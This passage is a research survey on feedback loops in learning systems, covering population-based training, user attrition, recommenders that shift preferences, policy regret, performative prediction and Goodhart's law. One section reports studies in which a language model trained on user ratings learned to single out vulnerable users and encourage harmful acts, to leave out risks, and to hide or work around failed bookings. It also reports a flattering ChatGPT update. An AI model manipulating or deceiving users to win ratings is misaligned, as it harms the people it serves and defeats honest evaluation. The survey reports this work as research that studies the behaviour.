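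A standard learner defected without population-based training, but learners trained with it often cooperated, even when the method ranked them after every round and so had only single rounds to optimize over.

Even without any outer selection, Q-learning, which here amounts to keeping an average reward for each action, failed in 10 of 30 runs by cooperating most of the time. The learner usually repeats its last action, so most of its records of cooperation come from rounds that followed cooperation, when the reward was 0, and most of its records of defection come from rounds that followed defection, when the reward was −0.5. Cooperation therefore looks at least as good as defection, although defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round. The lender's default rate on large loans was misleading for a similar reason. The failures depended on a particular starting point, and without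 it Q-learning always learned to defect.

### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each round, one user arrives and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click. Its prediction also determines the top article. If that article interests the user, users of the same type become more likely to visit. Their interest in that type of article also rises slightly.

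The comparison covered 20 trials with 20 learners each. Population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten rounds, made the learners accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and interests shifted further overall. Within a few hundred rounds, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, and caused less shift among the others.

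Ordinary training also changed the audience, so the behaviour can occur as a side effect even when the incentive is hidden. The simulation can't show how large these effects are on a real service, because Krueger and colleagues built both effects into it. Their results also required that the user types start out about equally common and that loyalty change faster than interests.

As a remedy, they proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up accuracy to make the next round easier, a competitor gets the easier round. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners ranked after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

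In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift. It also made learning harder when population-based training was off. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this setting, because the copies develop different audiences and good predictions for one audience may be wrong for another.

### Users who leave after poor predictions

A system can also lose users without any outer selection, simply by minimizing its average loss. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this process for several groups of users:

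next round's users = current users × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's loss rises, and the system retrains each round on the users it has. In one example, group A wants the number +1, group B wants −1, and the system must give everyone the same number. The loss is the squared distance from what the user wants, and the share who stay is e^(−loss). The average loss is lowest when the system gives the mean of what the users want.

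When the two groups are the same size, the mean is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this balance is unstable. The table shows what their equations give if the service starts with 1,800 users in group A and 1,200 in group B, and each group gains 1,000 users per round.

| Round | Group A | Group B | B's share of users | Average loss | Loss for group B | Share of B who stay |
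|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 40% | 0.96 | 1.44 | 24% |
| 5 | 2,267 | 1,260 | 36% | 0.92 | 1.65 | 19% |
| 10 | 2,893 | 1,170 | 29% | 0.82 | 2.03 | 13% |
| 15 | 4,075 | 1,102 | 21% | 0.67 | 2.48 | 8% |
| 20 | 6,012 | 1,064 | 15% | 0.51 | 2.89 | 6% |

The average loss falls by almost half while group B's loss doubles. If this continues, the average loss tends to zero, so the service will eventually meet any target above zero. The service also has no external regret, because it always picks the best number for the users it has. A guarantee that repeated retraining converges would not help group B, because the service converges to the number that group A wants.

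The number of users in group B hardly changes, because newcomers keep replacing those who leave. A company that counted only active users could therefore miss the problem. The last column shows the problem, but only to a company that knows which group each user belongs to.

This can happen even when the groups start out equal. In a 500-round simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a classifier on two groups that started at the same size and each gained 1,000 new users per round. One decision rule worked well for both groups, but the best rule for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. Chance differences in accuracy made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger one. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

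### Training for the worst-off group

If the service in the table always chose 0, the choice that minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, both groups would have a loss of 1 and would settle at about 1,580 users each. The average loss would stay at 1, so the service would miss a target of 0.6, which the original service eventually meets. It would also have fewer than half as many users as the original service has in round 20. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the worst-off group is open to the same objections as the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, including that it is too averse to risk.

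Services often don't know which group a user belongs to, so the paper's method, a form of distributionally robust optimization, works without group labels. It ignores every user whose loss is below a threshold and minimizes the average of

(loss − threshold)²

over the rest, with the ignored users counting as zero. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the service currently chooses 0.2. Group A's loss of 0.64 is below the threshold, so only group B's loss of 1.44 affects training, and the chosen number moves towards −1. It stops within about 0.05 of zero, whatever the sizes of the two groups.

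The designer states the smallest group share to protect, and the method derives a threshold from it. The resulting measure of loss is at least as high as the true loss of any group of that size or larger. If the service keeps the measure low enough, no group shrinks below the stated share, but Hashimoto and colleagues say this condition is hard to check in practice. In their 500-round simulation, the method kept accuracy at about 80%. Accuracy was 75% even for a group making up 1% of users.

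Hashimoto and colleagues also tested worst-group training with people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained it on 366,361 tweets with different proportions of African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand paid participants each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated the software and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the audience would change. For African-American English, worst-group training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

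These participants typed assigned tweets and only stated what they intended to do, so none of them left a service. Satisfaction also didn't follow the training loss exactly. Under worst-group training, it was higher for the minority dialect, apparently because participants valued correct suggestions for slang more than for common words.

The method can also protect the wrong people, because it can't distinguish a neglected minority from corrupted data or deliberate attacks, which also produce high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, where the high-loss cases it finds may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

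### Departures from a music service

Logs from a commercial music platform fit the same pattern. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 410 million user-item interactions and counted users as having left after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. Niche listeners might have left for other reasons, so these figures alone don't show that poor recommendations drove them away.

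Shashidhar and colleagues also built a model of the process, in which users of each type visit more often after a correct prediction and less often after a wrong one, while the recommender learns from whoever visits. If the two types are hard enough to tell apart, the minority starts to leave once the majority's share of users exceeds a threshold. In one simulation the threshold was 35%, so the favoured type drove out the other even when the two were equally common.

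The threshold can move as the audience changes. In another simulation with equal groups, the threshold started at 53%, and visits from both types increased. It then fell to 49%, after which one type gradually left. Good early retention therefore may not last. When Shashidhar and colleagues fitted the model to the platform's data, it predicted that niche users would leave. Training for equal error rates in the two groups reduced this effect in their experiments.

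### Recommenders that change what users like

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose preferences drift towards what they expect to be offered. The simulation is designed so that users with certain preferences choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. One recommender maximizes immediate engagement, while another uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over ten rounds.

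The table gives three scores for each recommender's choices, based on users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The penalized versions maximized all three scores together.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
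| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender gets the most engagement, but its choices have slightly negative value when judged by users' starting preferences. The short-term recommender shifts users in the same direction, but less. As in the news simulation, a system can change its users even if it ignores its future effects on them.

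A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of the users on simulated logs of what they saw and chose. A penalized long-term recommender trained against this model got a combined score of 15.5, almost as high as the 16.1 for one trained on the simulated users themselves. The model's estimates were less accurate for the unpenalized long-term recommender, which was manipulative. Its estimated combined score was 8.9 and its true score was 6.3, but the estimate still ranked it below the penalized one.

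Neither comparison settles whether a change is bad. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that some users welcome changes in their tastes, and that a designer can identify unwelcome changes only by learning what people want their preferences to be. Someone who came to enjoy jazz through a music app might be glad they did, but a penalty based on starting preferences would still penalize the app for the change. Carroll and colleagues agree that a system should not try to keep preferences fixed, and they treat a large departure from both reference points as a reason to investigate.

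### Language models trained on user feedback

Language models can learn to exploit particular users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as drug use. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a few rated encouragement highly. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

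If each harmful reply counts as a loss of 1, harming all of these users gives an average loss of 0.02, well within a 5% target. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference from the original model.

In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who did it had a good experience and then gave the chatbot better ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. This is closer to auto-induced shift, because the chatbot's advice changes the person who gives the next rating. But Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic.

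The remedies tested worked only partly. Adding safety examples made little difference, even at 75% of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations with a second model often reduced harm, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a flight-booking task, for example, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking.

Feedback from real users has caused a milder problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, along with other changes, may have contributed to the flattery. The company also compares candidate models by releasing them to a small number of users and measuring ratings and usage. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers found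 the new model slightly "off", but good results with users persuaded OpenAI to launch it.

Choosing between models in this way resembles the selection step in population-based training. If a trial lasts long enough for a model to affect how its users behave later, the company may unintentionally select for that effect. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The statement does not establish that the update changed what users wanted.

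### Experiments with real users

The best evidence that a deployed feed can change its users comes from the social network X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. Party identification and hostility between parties did not change measurably.

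Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who had switched to the algorithm followed more conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. This may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning their algorithms off. But the two groups on X had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

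Shorter exposure may have little effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a website resembling YouTube, in which more partisan recommendations had limited effects on attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of months of use.

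The X experiment shows that a feed can change opinions, but not that the algorithm learned to change them because doing so made users more predictable. The simulations show that training can produce this behaviour, but their designers chose how the simulated users respond. Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which manipulation would be rewarded, and say they can't guarantee that their results apply to real people. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps.

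Language models now often play the users in such simulations, which makes the simulations differ further from reality. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more flattering than real ones and more similar to each other, and that their feedback developed differently over several turns. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests recommenders in ten-turn loops with a simulated user. It attributes 48% of the simulator's errors to randomness or to circumstances the simulator can't observe. It treats the simulator's output as an approximate reward for training, not a reliable forecast of what a person will do.

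Data from a real platform can also mislead if researchers only compare whoever is present at different times. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of Brexit discussions on Reddit, found that apparent polarization came from who stayed, not from people changing their minds. To distinguish these effects, a platform has to follow the same people over time and find out what became of those who left. To measure its own influence, it also needs a randomly chosen group that does not receive its recommendations. That group has to include new users, because the X experiment suggests that turning an algorithm off may not undo changes it has already made.

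## Comparing a learner with what another policy would have faced

A learner can have almost no external regret while making its own situation worse. Suppose that whenever a delivery company overloads its vans, it misses every delivery window the next day, however it loads the vans that day. Each day's loss is the share of windows missed, so a company that overloads its vans every day has a loss of 1 from the second day on. External regret compares its losses with what another choice would have lost on the same days. Normal loads would also have missed every window from the second day on, so the company's regret is never more than its first-day loss. But if the company had always loaded its vans normally and missed 5% of windows, its total loss after 1,000 days would have been about 50 instead of at least 999.

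Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe a learner of this kind in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. It finds an action after which every option has the maximum loss in the next round, and keeps choosing that action. They say such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

### Policy regret

If the loss in round t can depend on all the learner's choices so far, x₁ to xₜ, external regret is

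Σ lossₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − minimum over y of Σ lossₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

The comparison describes something that could never happen. The environment reacts to the choices the learner really made, while the learner somehow makes choice y in every round. Policy regret instead assumes that the learner had chosen y from the start and that the environment had reacted to that:

Σ lossₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − minimum over y of Σ lossₜ(y, …, y)

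The company that overloads its vans has a policy regret of about 950 after 1,000 days. If the environment doesn't react to the learner, the two formulas give the same number.

Low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which the player's reward depends on its last two actions. If they were the same, the player earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they were different, it earns nothing, whatever it does next. The table shows average rewards per round for three ways of playing with two actions, A and B.

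| Sequence | Player's reward | Best fixed action in the same situations | Best fixed action from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B in turn | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, A, B, B, repeated | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Always playing A gives no policy regret but large external regret, and alternating gives the reverse. The sequence in the last row does well by both measures, although the paper says that no sequence can in this game.

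### Credit for creating easy situations

Policy regret shows when a learner makes its situations harder, but if the learner makes them easier, the lower loss counts in its favour. For example, after adding the surcharge, the parcel company keeps all 500 suburban customers out of every 1,000 original customers, but only about 133 of the 500 in the city centre. It then misses about 32 delivery windows instead of 105. If only misses count, its policy regret relative to having no surcharge is −73, so the surcharge looks like an improvement.

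The result changes if the loss includes a penalty for each customer who leaves. With a penalty of 0.5, the total loss is 32 + 367 × 0.5, or about 215, and policy regret is 110. The surcharge looks harmful whenever the penalty is above 0.2, the expected loss from serving a city-centre customer. External regret is zero with or without the penalty.

The same problem affects the prediction test by Krueger and colleagues. With a variance of 1, the shortcut has a long-run error of 1.25 a round and the intended solution has 2, so a learner that behaves as intended has a policy regret of 0.75 a round. Policy regret can reflect the harm of changing the mix of situations only if the loss already includes that harm.

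### When one early choice fixes every later loss

No learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses only the first move. Any learner has some option y that it picks first with probability p > 0. An environment can give a loss of 1 in every later round if the first choice was y, and 0 otherwise.

The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p × (T − 1). Always choosing any one option other than y would have led to no loss, so policy regret grows in proportion to T. With ten options, at least one has a probability of 10% or more, so in some environment of this kind the learner's expected loss is at least 0.1 in each round after the first. Nothing the learner does after the first round can reduce this loss. Its external regret is zero because, within each round, all options have the same loss.

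Widely used algorithms can also fail less abruptly. EXP3, a standard method for learners that see only the loss of the option they chose, picks options at random, favouring those that have done well. Suppose the environment sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. EXP3 then drifts towards choosing all options equally often, and with ten options it keeps losing about 0.1 a round indefinitely. If it had stuck to any one option, its average loss would have tended to zero.

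### Holding each choice for a block of rounds

Low policy regret is possible if the environment has limited memory, meaning that the loss depends only on the current choice and the previous m choices. Arora and colleagues modify any algorithm with low external regret so that it keeps each option it picks for a block of τ rounds, then receives only the average loss over that block.

During the first m rounds of a block, the environment may still be reacting to the previous option. After that, it behaves as if the learner had always used the current one, so most of the block shows what that option would really have led to. If the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the slowed version's policy regret is at most

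τ × R(T/τ) + m × T/τ + τ

The first term is the original regret, multiplied because each mistake now lasts a whole block. The second accounts for the m unreliable rounds in each block, and the third for an unfinished block at the end.

Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. If R(J) grows like J^q, the two terms grow at the same rate when τ is about T^((1−q)/(2−q)), and the total grows like T^(1/(2−q)). An algorithm with regret of order √T has q = 1/2, so its policy regret is of order T^(2/3). If external regret is exactly √T and m is 1, external regret over a million rounds is 1,000, or 0.001 a round. With blocks of 100, the bound on policy regret is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100, or about 0.02 a round.

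The bound is much larger when the environment reacts slowly. With m = 100, the best block length is roughly 3,200 rounds, and the bound is about 0.091 a round after a million rounds. The method works without knowing m, but choosing the best block length requires it. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* notes that later work proved that no algorithm can beat T^(2/3) in general when the learner sees only the loss of its own choice.

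The same paper shows that slowing down is unnecessary in some games between two learning algorithms. If both algorithms have low external regret and are stable, meaning that changing a few of the opponent's moves barely alters their own, both also have low policy regret. EXP3 is stable in this sense. But the paper's version of policy regret changes only the player's last m choices, where m is small compared with √T, so it would leave out slower effects, such as customers gradually leaving over many years.

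### Opponents with a fixed way of reacting

Many real tasks have several steps, and other people's actions affect what happens next. Researchers model these tasks as Markov games, in which the learner plays repeated episodes against an opponent who may adapt. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) gives the example of a government that sets tax rates while its citizens respond, perhaps by moving somewhere with lower taxes.

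Limiting the opponent's memory is provably not enough to make learning feasible. Even if the opponent always reacts to the same policy in the same way, the learner may have to try a large share of all policies to find a good one. With two actions, five states and ten steps, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million billion. Learning becomes feasible if the opponent also reacts similarly to similar policies, because the learner can then use each trial to learn about policies it hasn't tried. Under these conditions, policy regret grows with √T.

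*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains the same √T rate when the learner sees only part of the situation, and proves that no algorithm can improve on it. This rate is better than the T^(2/3) of the 2012 setting because the opponent's way of reacting never changes, so old data remain useful. In the 2012 setting, losses can also change over time for reasons unrelated to the learner.

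The 2026 algorithm still relies on keeping a policy for a while:

1. It finds all the models of the game and the opponent that fit the data well.
2. It picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable of these models.
3. It plays this policy for m − 1 episodes and ignores the results, so that the opponent has time to adjust.
4. It keeps the policy for up to 2 episodes the first time, then up to 4, 8 and so on, but stops early if the results contradict the model.

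The early stop is essential because without it the algorithm could commit to a bad policy for a large part of the record. Arora gives a game in which this lowers the reward by at least a quarter of a point per episode.

Another result covers opponents whose memory fades but never disappears completely. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the learner needs about 100 episodes of adjustment after each change of policy if the opponent's memory of each policy shrinks by 10% per episode, and about 1,000 if it shrinks by 1%. The first-move example is the extreme case, in which memory never fades.

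These are strong conditions. The true opponent must be among the models the algorithm considers, and its reactions must not jump when the learner's policy changes slightly. The theorem shows how much data a learner needs, but the planning step is very hard to compute in general, so it does not provide a practical algorithm for large problems.

### Predictors that change their own data

Policy regret compares total losses. Researchers in performative prediction study what happens when a company repeatedly retrains a model whose predictions affect the outcomes. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask whether prediction sets can have the right coverage once a model is stable in this sense.

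Their answer depends on how strongly the data react to the model. The data are L-sensitive if changing the model by a distance d changes the probability of any event by at most L × d. In their lending example, the bank gives loans to applicants whose credit score, from 0 to 1, is above a threshold. Receiving a loan changes an applicant's chance of later repaying by λ. Then L = λ × B, where B is the highest density of scores.

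Suppose λ is 0.2 and B is 2. Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.55 gives loans to at most another 2 × 0.05 = 10% of applicants, and changes their chance of repaying by 20 percentage points. The probability of any outcome therefore changes by at most 2 percentage points, which is 0.4 × 0.05, so L is 0.4. The reaction is stronger if loans have a larger effect or if more applicants have scores near the threshold.

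The question is trivial unless the prediction sets must also be informative. A bank that always answers "this applicant will either repay or default" has perfect coverage at every equilibrium, so the smallest achievable coverage error is zero however strongly people react. Mahrous and Di Pietro first require only that the set sometimes excludes an answer. This is too weak for their results on sample size, because a procedure could still give the full set for all but a tiny share of inputs, so they require sets that exclude an answer for at least a fixed share τ of inputs on average.

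### Strong and weak reactions

When L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no procedure can guarantee both correct coverage at equilibrium and informative sets, however much data it has. Their proof uses two environments that look almost the same.

Suppose a lender's forecasts are self-fulfilling, because people with good forecasts get cheaper loans. In one environment, the true chance of repayment is always 0.05 percentage points above the forecast, up to a ceiling of 99.95%. In the other, it is always 0.05 points below, down to a floor of 0.05%. Repeated retraining moves the forecast to the ceiling in the first environment, where almost everyone ends up repaying, and to the floor in the second, where almost everyone ends up defaulting. But at a forecast of 50%, a sample of 1,000 borrowers has a standard error of 1.6 points, far too large to tell the environments apart. The lender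 must either guess which answer to exclude or exclude neither. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because for any sample size there is a pair of environments whose difference is too small to detect. In simulations of such a pair with 5,000 observations or more, the paper's algorithm gave the full set of answers over 99.7% of the time.

The conformal controller's long-run bound still holds in these environments, even if the sets are uninformative, because it covers any sequence of data, including data that depend on the controller's outputs. The lender could also stop retraining and calibrate its sets on fresh data collected while one model is in use. Ordinary conformal prediction then gives the right coverage for that model at any L, as long as people react to the model and not to the sets.

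The informativeness requirement does not rule out the alternating predictor. With a 90% target, this predictor gives an empty set, which excludes every answer, in one round out of ten, so it meets the requirement for any τ up to 0.1. Its average coverage is 90% at every equilibrium. The proofs do not cover such mixtures because they rely on the assumption that, in the hard examples, a procedure gives the full set either always or never. The results hold for procedures that must always exclude something, but not for those that can mix full and empty sets. Even a procedure that always excludes something may not be useful. For example, it could give a parcel delivery window of 8:00 to 19:59.

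When L is below 1, both aims are achievable, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Suppose the true chance of repayment is *a* + L × forecast. At equilibrium the forecast is correct, so it equals *a*/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, raising *a* from 0.050 to 0.051 raises the equilibrium from 50% to 51%. Any error in *a* is therefore ten times larger in the forecast, so the lender must estimate *a* ten times more precisely than if L were 0, which takes a hundred times as much data. With L = 0.5, it takes four times as much.

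These multiples show only roughly how the data requirement grows. In the paper's simulations, bringing the coverage error below 2 points took roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97 observations. This is about 200 at L = 0 and 1,290 at L = 0.7, a sixfold increase, whereas the simple formula gives an elevenfold one. The 1/(1 − L)² rate also assumes a well-behaved loss function. Without that assumption, the paper's algorithm may need data in proportion to 1/(1 − L)³, which is a thousand times as much at L = 0.9 as at L = 0.

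The method that achieves the faster rate retrains the model repeatedly, discards the early versions and averages the later ones. It then deploys the averaged model and collects new data to calibrate the prediction sets. If the model is a distance d from equilibrium, coverage at equilibrium is at most L × d below the target.

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested this method on real credit records, simulating applicants who changed their features in response to the model. As these responses grew stronger, the coverage of sets calibrated only on data from before the model's release fell well below the 90% target, while their width hardly changed. The new method kept coverage close to 90% with much wider sets. Because the older method had no fresh calibration data, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that data and how much from retraining.

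### Loosening a safe rule in small steps

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the model fixed and adjusts only one threshold, which sets how cautious the decisions are. In its credit example, the system approves low-risk applicants automatically and sends the rest to a person for review. The loss is the share of all applicants whom the system approves and who later fall seriously behind on payments.

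Sending everyone to review incurs no loss, but Li and colleagues call such a choice "not useful in practice". They therefore require the final loss to be close to the limit as well as below it. This requirement would not guarantee that a general learner is useful, since the alternating predictor also has exactly the permitted loss. It works better here because the system has only one threshold and can get its loss close to the limit only by approving more people.

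The procedure starts with the safe threshold. In each round, it collects data under the current threshold and moves to the least cautious one for which

estimated loss + margin for sampling error + τ × change in threshold ≤ limit

The user chooses τ to allow for people's reactions. Suppose the limit is 30%, current data suggest a loss of 10% at a threshold 0.15 lower, the sampling margin is 3% and τ is 1. The total is 10% + 3% + (1 × 15%) = 28%, so the procedure allows the change. It stops when the steps become small. If τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity of the loss, then with high probability the loss stays within the limit at every stage and ends close to it.

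Unlike the results on equilibrium coverage, this guarantee has no cut-off at a sensitivity of 1. Stronger reactions only require smaller steps, and doubling τ roughly doubles the maximum number of rounds. The cut-off doesn't apply because the procedure starts from a safe rule and doesn't retrain the model, so it doesn't need to determine where repeated retraining would lead.

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on the same credit dataset as Mahrous and Di Pietro, with 2,000 applicants per round and a limit of 30%. In the simulation, applicants could lower their estimated risk by 0.3 if this would get them approved. The procedure stayed within the limit and ended less than 8.2 points below it when τ was large enough. Some smaller values of τ also worked, although the theorem didn't cover them.

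With too little data, the procedure can still fall back on the degenerate solution. The experiment used an approximate formula for the sampling margin. With Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no approximation, no step size would have satisfied the procedure's conditions at these settings. The procedure would then have sent every applicant to review and still met the limit.

The procedure also needs the outcomes of applicants it did not approve automatically, which at the start means all applicants. If the reviewers refuse some of them, those outcomes are missing, and the estimated loss at a threshold that approves more applicants automatically may be wrong.

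### Which assumptions a company can check

A lender can easily check some of these conditions from ordinary records. It can count how often its sets exclude an answer, measure the sets' size, and see whether its model stops changing after repeated retraining, although a stable model may still serve some people badly.

Sensitivity is much harder to measure. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments. Suppose the bank tries thresholds of 0.60 and 0.55 on 1,000 applicants each and finds repayment rates of 90% and 88%. Dividing the 0.02 difference in repayment rates by the 0.05 difference in thresholds gives an L of 0.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to about 0.95. The bank might need no extra data, or nearly 400 times as much. A larger pilot would narrow the interval, but only for those two thresholds, whereas L is the largest reaction between any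 two. Comparing repayment rates also misses other changes in the data, so it may underestimate L.

L also depends on how the bank measures the distance between models. If credit scores ran from 0 to 100, the same bank would have an L of 0.004 instead of 0.4, even though nobody's behaviour had changed. In the proofs, the model's output is a forecast probability, so an L of 1 means that the true chance moves as much as the forecast does. A bank would need to put its estimate of L on a comparable scale before using 1 as a warning level.

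Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true sensitivity is typically unknown and suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the problem. The gradual procedure allows a partial check, because after each step the lender can compare the new loss with the loss it had estimated. If the difference is larger than sampling error and τ × the step can explain, τ is too small, but by then the new threshold is already in use. Small, smooth reactions also can't rule out a sudden one later, for example if a new threshold makes it worthwhile for someone to sell advice on how to pass.

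Memory is also only partly testable. A company can change its policy, change it back and measure how long customers take to return to their earlier behaviour. If they return within a month, blocks of several months may be long enough. If they never return, perhaps because a surcharge drove them to a competitor, the company cannot tell from a single city's records what would have happened without the surcharge.

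To estimate policy regret in that case, the company needs separate populations that start out alike. It could open in 20 similar cities, choose 10 at random for the surcharge, and keep each city's policy in place from the first day. The comparison would need to include everyone who might have ordered a parcel, since the surcharge affects who becomes a customer.

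## What the cases share, and which measure detects which failure

In each of these cases, people judge a system by a number that can look good while the system does its job badly. Economists call a similar problem Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. For example, if a central bank targets one measure of the money supply because it has moved with the wider economy, the link may weaken. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites a comparison of developed countries in which the targeted measure of money related to the economy differently from other measures of money. Most people now know the law in a later form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

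### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure and its goal can come apart:

- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also chooses lucky ones.
- Extremal: the measure follows the goal in ordinary conditions but not at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can handle.
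- Causal: acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal. Someone who builds many windmills in a windy place may slow the wind.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals responds to the measure. In a story about colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

New York's surgical report cards fit the adversarial type well. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra story, an agent finds something that affects the measure but that the regulator ignored, and changes it. For surgeons, this is the part of a patient's illness that databases don't record.

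Recommenders fit the causal type because their choices change who uses the service and what those people like. The alternating predictor also fits, as a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. It sets its coverage directly without affecting the goal, like a teacher who changes grades. A learner can lower its external regret in a similar way by making its alternatives worse, as in an example from Arora and colleagues.

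Filtered answers from language models fit the extremal type, because at the strictest targets the measured success can come mostly from empty answers.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional type doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The lender illustrates the objection. Judging groups by 25 trial loans selects for bad luck, so the groups that fail look worse than they are. But a lender that cared only about profit, with no target for its default rate, could make the same mistake, and would correct it if it could see new outcomes after refusing.

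Two other cases hardly fit the pattern. Lekeufack and colleagues fixed the parked robot's caution in advance, so the distance target did not affect it. Waymo chose to drive in places and at hours in which human drivers crash more often, which made its record look worse.

### A limit instead of a score

Manheim and Garrabrant represent selection as a threshold, where the regulator permits every state in which the measure is high enough. Similarly, a long-run loss bound permits every policy with an average loss of at most 5%, without ranking them, so it permits degenerate solutions but doesn't favour them. A parcel company that never misses because all its windows last twelve hours satisfies the bound no better than one that misses 4.9% of the time with useful windows.

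*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines strong and benign effects by what happens as the threshold rises towards its highest possible value. The effect is strong if the goal falls to its minimum, and benign if the goal still reaches its maximum even though the measure becomes less and less informative about differences between the remaining cases. When the goal and the measurement error are independent, both follow a bell curve, and the goal has twice the error's variance, the goal rises by about two thirds of each increase in the threshold. In another example, the error is prone to extreme values, and very high scores come almost entirely from error.

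For the parcel company, raising the threshold means lowering the target towards zero. Only a whole-day window guarantees no misses, so the strong effect occurs in the limit. A company that assigns whole-day windows at random can give useful windows to 48% of customers at a 5% target, about 10% at a 1% target and none at zero. These definitions do not determine what happens at a fixed target of 5%, which depends on what else influences the company.

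### Available, favoured and visible

It helps to ask separately whether a degenerate solution is available, whether anything pushes the learner towards it, and whether the reported figures would reveal it.

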